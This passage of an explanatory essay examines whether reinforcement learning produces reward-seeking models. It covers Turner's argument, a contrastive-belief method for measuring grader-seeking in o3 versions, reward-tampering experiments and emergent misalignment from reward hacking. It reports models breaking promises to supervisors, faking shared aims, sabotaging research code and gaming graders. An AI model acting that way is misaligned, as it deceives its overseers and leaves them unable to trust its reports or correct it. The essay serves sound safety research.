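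Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. In the training room, it favours all three robots equally. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced people who mostly care about other things.

Another objection is that reinforcement learning provably finds the best policy, which is to press the button if that earns the most reward. But the proofs assume that the learner keeps exploring every option, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if the proofs applied to people, anyone's learning process could force them to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

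Turner also claims more broadly that a reward doesn't express how good an outcome is and is better understood as a schedule for shaping a network. This goes too far if it covers measurement, because an observer can use the supervisor's rule to rank two finished robots, whatever either of them is pursuing. The claim is more convincing about control, because writing down a goal as a reward doesn't by itself put that goal into the robot.

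### Replies to Turner

Some researchers defend the usual way of talking about reward as a sensible division of labour, in which the designer chooses a reward that favours good behaviour and the learner's job is to maximise it. If an algorithm failed to raise the reward, people would switch to another algorithm.

This is a good account of how to design a training process, and it's compatible with most of Turner's argument. Here "maximise" describes the learning algorithm, and the finished robot may contain nothing that refers to reward. The division of labour works well when a robot is used in the conditions it was trained in, but it gives no assurance about the green bin and the red postbox.

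Another reply is that the argument depends on the training algorithm. Turner later added a note limiting the argument to methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions. Some other systems learn to predict reward and then choose the plan with the highest predicted reward, which looks much more like pursuing reward. Even a simple training method could in principle produce a network that plans this way.

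Planning doesn't guarantee that the reward will keep controlling what a system does, though. *Reward Function Design* points out that a system that plans usually judges its plans by its learned forecasts of value, and uses the actual reward only after it has acted. Similarly, people can avoid an addictive drug because they expect addiction to be bad, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's effects, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is wise from the person's point of view, but a designer who relied on the reward to determine behaviour would have lost control.

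The most damaging reply is that a language model has already read about rewards, graders and AI training when reinforcement learning starts. It can therefore think about reward from the first step, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner noted in 2022 that the essay hadn't analysed this case, and has since withdrawn the part of the argument that assumed systems wouldn't know about reward early in training.

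Turner still distinguishes between wanting the reward signal and finding an unintended way to pass a test. A model that writes the expected answers into its program has certainly found an unintended way to pass, but this doesn't show that it wants the reward. In 2024 Denison and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing whether models want the reward itself. They trained models on a series of increasingly serious exploits and then gave them access to the code that calculated their reward. The models altered that code in well under 1% of trials. This fits Turner's view, although a model might also leave the code alone because it had learned that tampering was wrong or because it expected someone to notice.

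### How to measure reward-seeking

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show which goal it has. The model may write "to get a higher reward" as shorthand for doing well, or act on a guess about its grader (the automatic process that scores its output) without mentioning the guess. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believed about their graders and observed whether their behaviour changed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

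This measure is broader than Turner's definition because it counts both models that seek the grader's approval as an end in itself and models that seek it because approval protects them from being modified. The shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives an example from a model late in its training. When a user asked for a random odd number and stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

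Putting the grader's preference in the prompt is generally a poor test, because capable models may recognise it as a test. Some chose the user's side, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore trained each belief into the model with about 4,600 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, written as though the belief were true. The documents described what each party preferred but never how an AI system behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

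Teaching a model one belief isn't enough. Suppose it learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

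gap = rate(grader prefers double, users single) − rate(grader prefers single, users double)

The "rate" is how often a copy uses double quotes. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users to the same extent would have a gap of −40, and one that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap of 0.

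Højmark and colleagues used the difference in log-odds for averages over many tests. The odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate. Rises from 50% to 73% and from 90% to 96% both count as 1 on this scale. This matters because a habit that a model already follows 90% of the time can grow by at most 10 percentage points.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, over three matters of coding style that have no right answer. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training in all three comparisons. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase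 was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

In one test of honesty, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often models broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
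| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed its behavior little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal. The model then kept its promises despite what it had learned about the leadership's wishes, and it broke them when it had the opposite beliefs. A tester who saw only the 9% would probably have concluded that the model was fairly honest. A second test, which tempted models to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

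To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each time. On three other tests, it wrongly favoured the grader by a small margin for the model trained to please users, possibly because that model had learned its role least well. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat at coding. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, up from 33 in the original, and 15 for the other, up from 2. The documents never mentioned the models' ways of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a few tricks.

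The trend in o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers had to revise the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so if the method found no gap in a new model, that could mean the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed. The comparison between early and late versions is more trustworthy than any single gap, because both versions learned from the same documents.

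Anthropic's models also show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled attempts at training tasks, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These results show that models can represent a grader internally and that this can affect what they do, but not whose side a model would take in a conflict.

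### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If all three robots do equally well in the training room, something other than the reward must determine which one training produces. One influence is the model's habits before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which training strengthens frequently used strategies faster. What a model learns therefore depends heavily on its initial habits, and a mediocre answer can crowd out a better one that the model gives less often.

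*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It uses a simplified mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn high reward without any thought of it. Even if a system rarely reasons about reward at first, enough diversity can make that reasoning dominant by the end of training.

A simple calculation shows how training on a reward could make a model pursue it. Suppose a model trains on several tasks, each with its own useful trick, such as one for sorting lists. The model uses the right trick on 10% of its attempts. On 0.1% of attempts, it uses a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which works equally well on every task. On each attempt, training strengthens a strategy on average in proportion to how often the model uses it. So at first, each attempt at sorting strengthens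 the sorting trick 100 times as much as the general strategy. But attempts at the other tasks also strengthen the general strategy, and they don't strengthen the sorting trick.

| Number of equally common tasks | Initial growth of the general strategy relative to each habit |
|---|---|
| 10 | one-tenth as fast |
| 100 | equally fast |
| 1,000 | ten times as fast |

The total amount of training is the same in each row. If the general strategy started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many tasks to keep up. *Physics of RL* reports a similar boundary, which is nearly straight when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

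The calculation favours any strategy that works everywhere, so it would favour doing what the user intended as much as pleasing the grader if both earned the same reward. Turner made this point in 2022, accepting that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward but adding that it selects just as strongly for doing the tasks. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes, and there pleasing the grader earns more. Varied tasks can therefore break coincidences like the one between the coin and the right-hand end of a level, but they may also favour pleasing the grader, the one strategy that succeeds wherever a grader is present, including where the grader is wrong.

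### What else models learn from successful cheating

Rewarding a model for one kind of bad behavior can also teach it others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used invented documents or prompts to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with people who had harmful plans and trying to sabotage research code.

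Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

When the prompt used during training told the model that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues explain that it reduces the conflict between what the developer appears to intend and what the grader rewards. A successful cheat rewards the model for defying its instructions only if those instructions forbid cheating.

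Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer another explanation for how cheating spreads. They suggest that training on shortcuts teaches a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and as something it can manipulate in other settings. This may well be part of the explanation, and it fits the results from Redwood Research's two models. But it doesn't easily explain why permission to cheat makes so much difference, since a model that cheats with permission also learns that the evaluator is separate from the task.

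Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy and cite later work in which undesirable behaviour still spread. Inoculation also leaves the model cheating, so the developer's score remains inflated.

Training a model on text about cheating can change how often it cheats, even without any reward. In the preliminary study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. Depending on the documents, the models cheated more or less than before. Two developers could therefore use identical reward functions and get models that behave differently, because the models' training included different documents or instructions.

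Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them. This is encouraging evidence for the fifth premise, but a model might also improve on many benchmarks by becoming better at recognising what graders want. Teaching two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about the grader would help distinguish these explanations.
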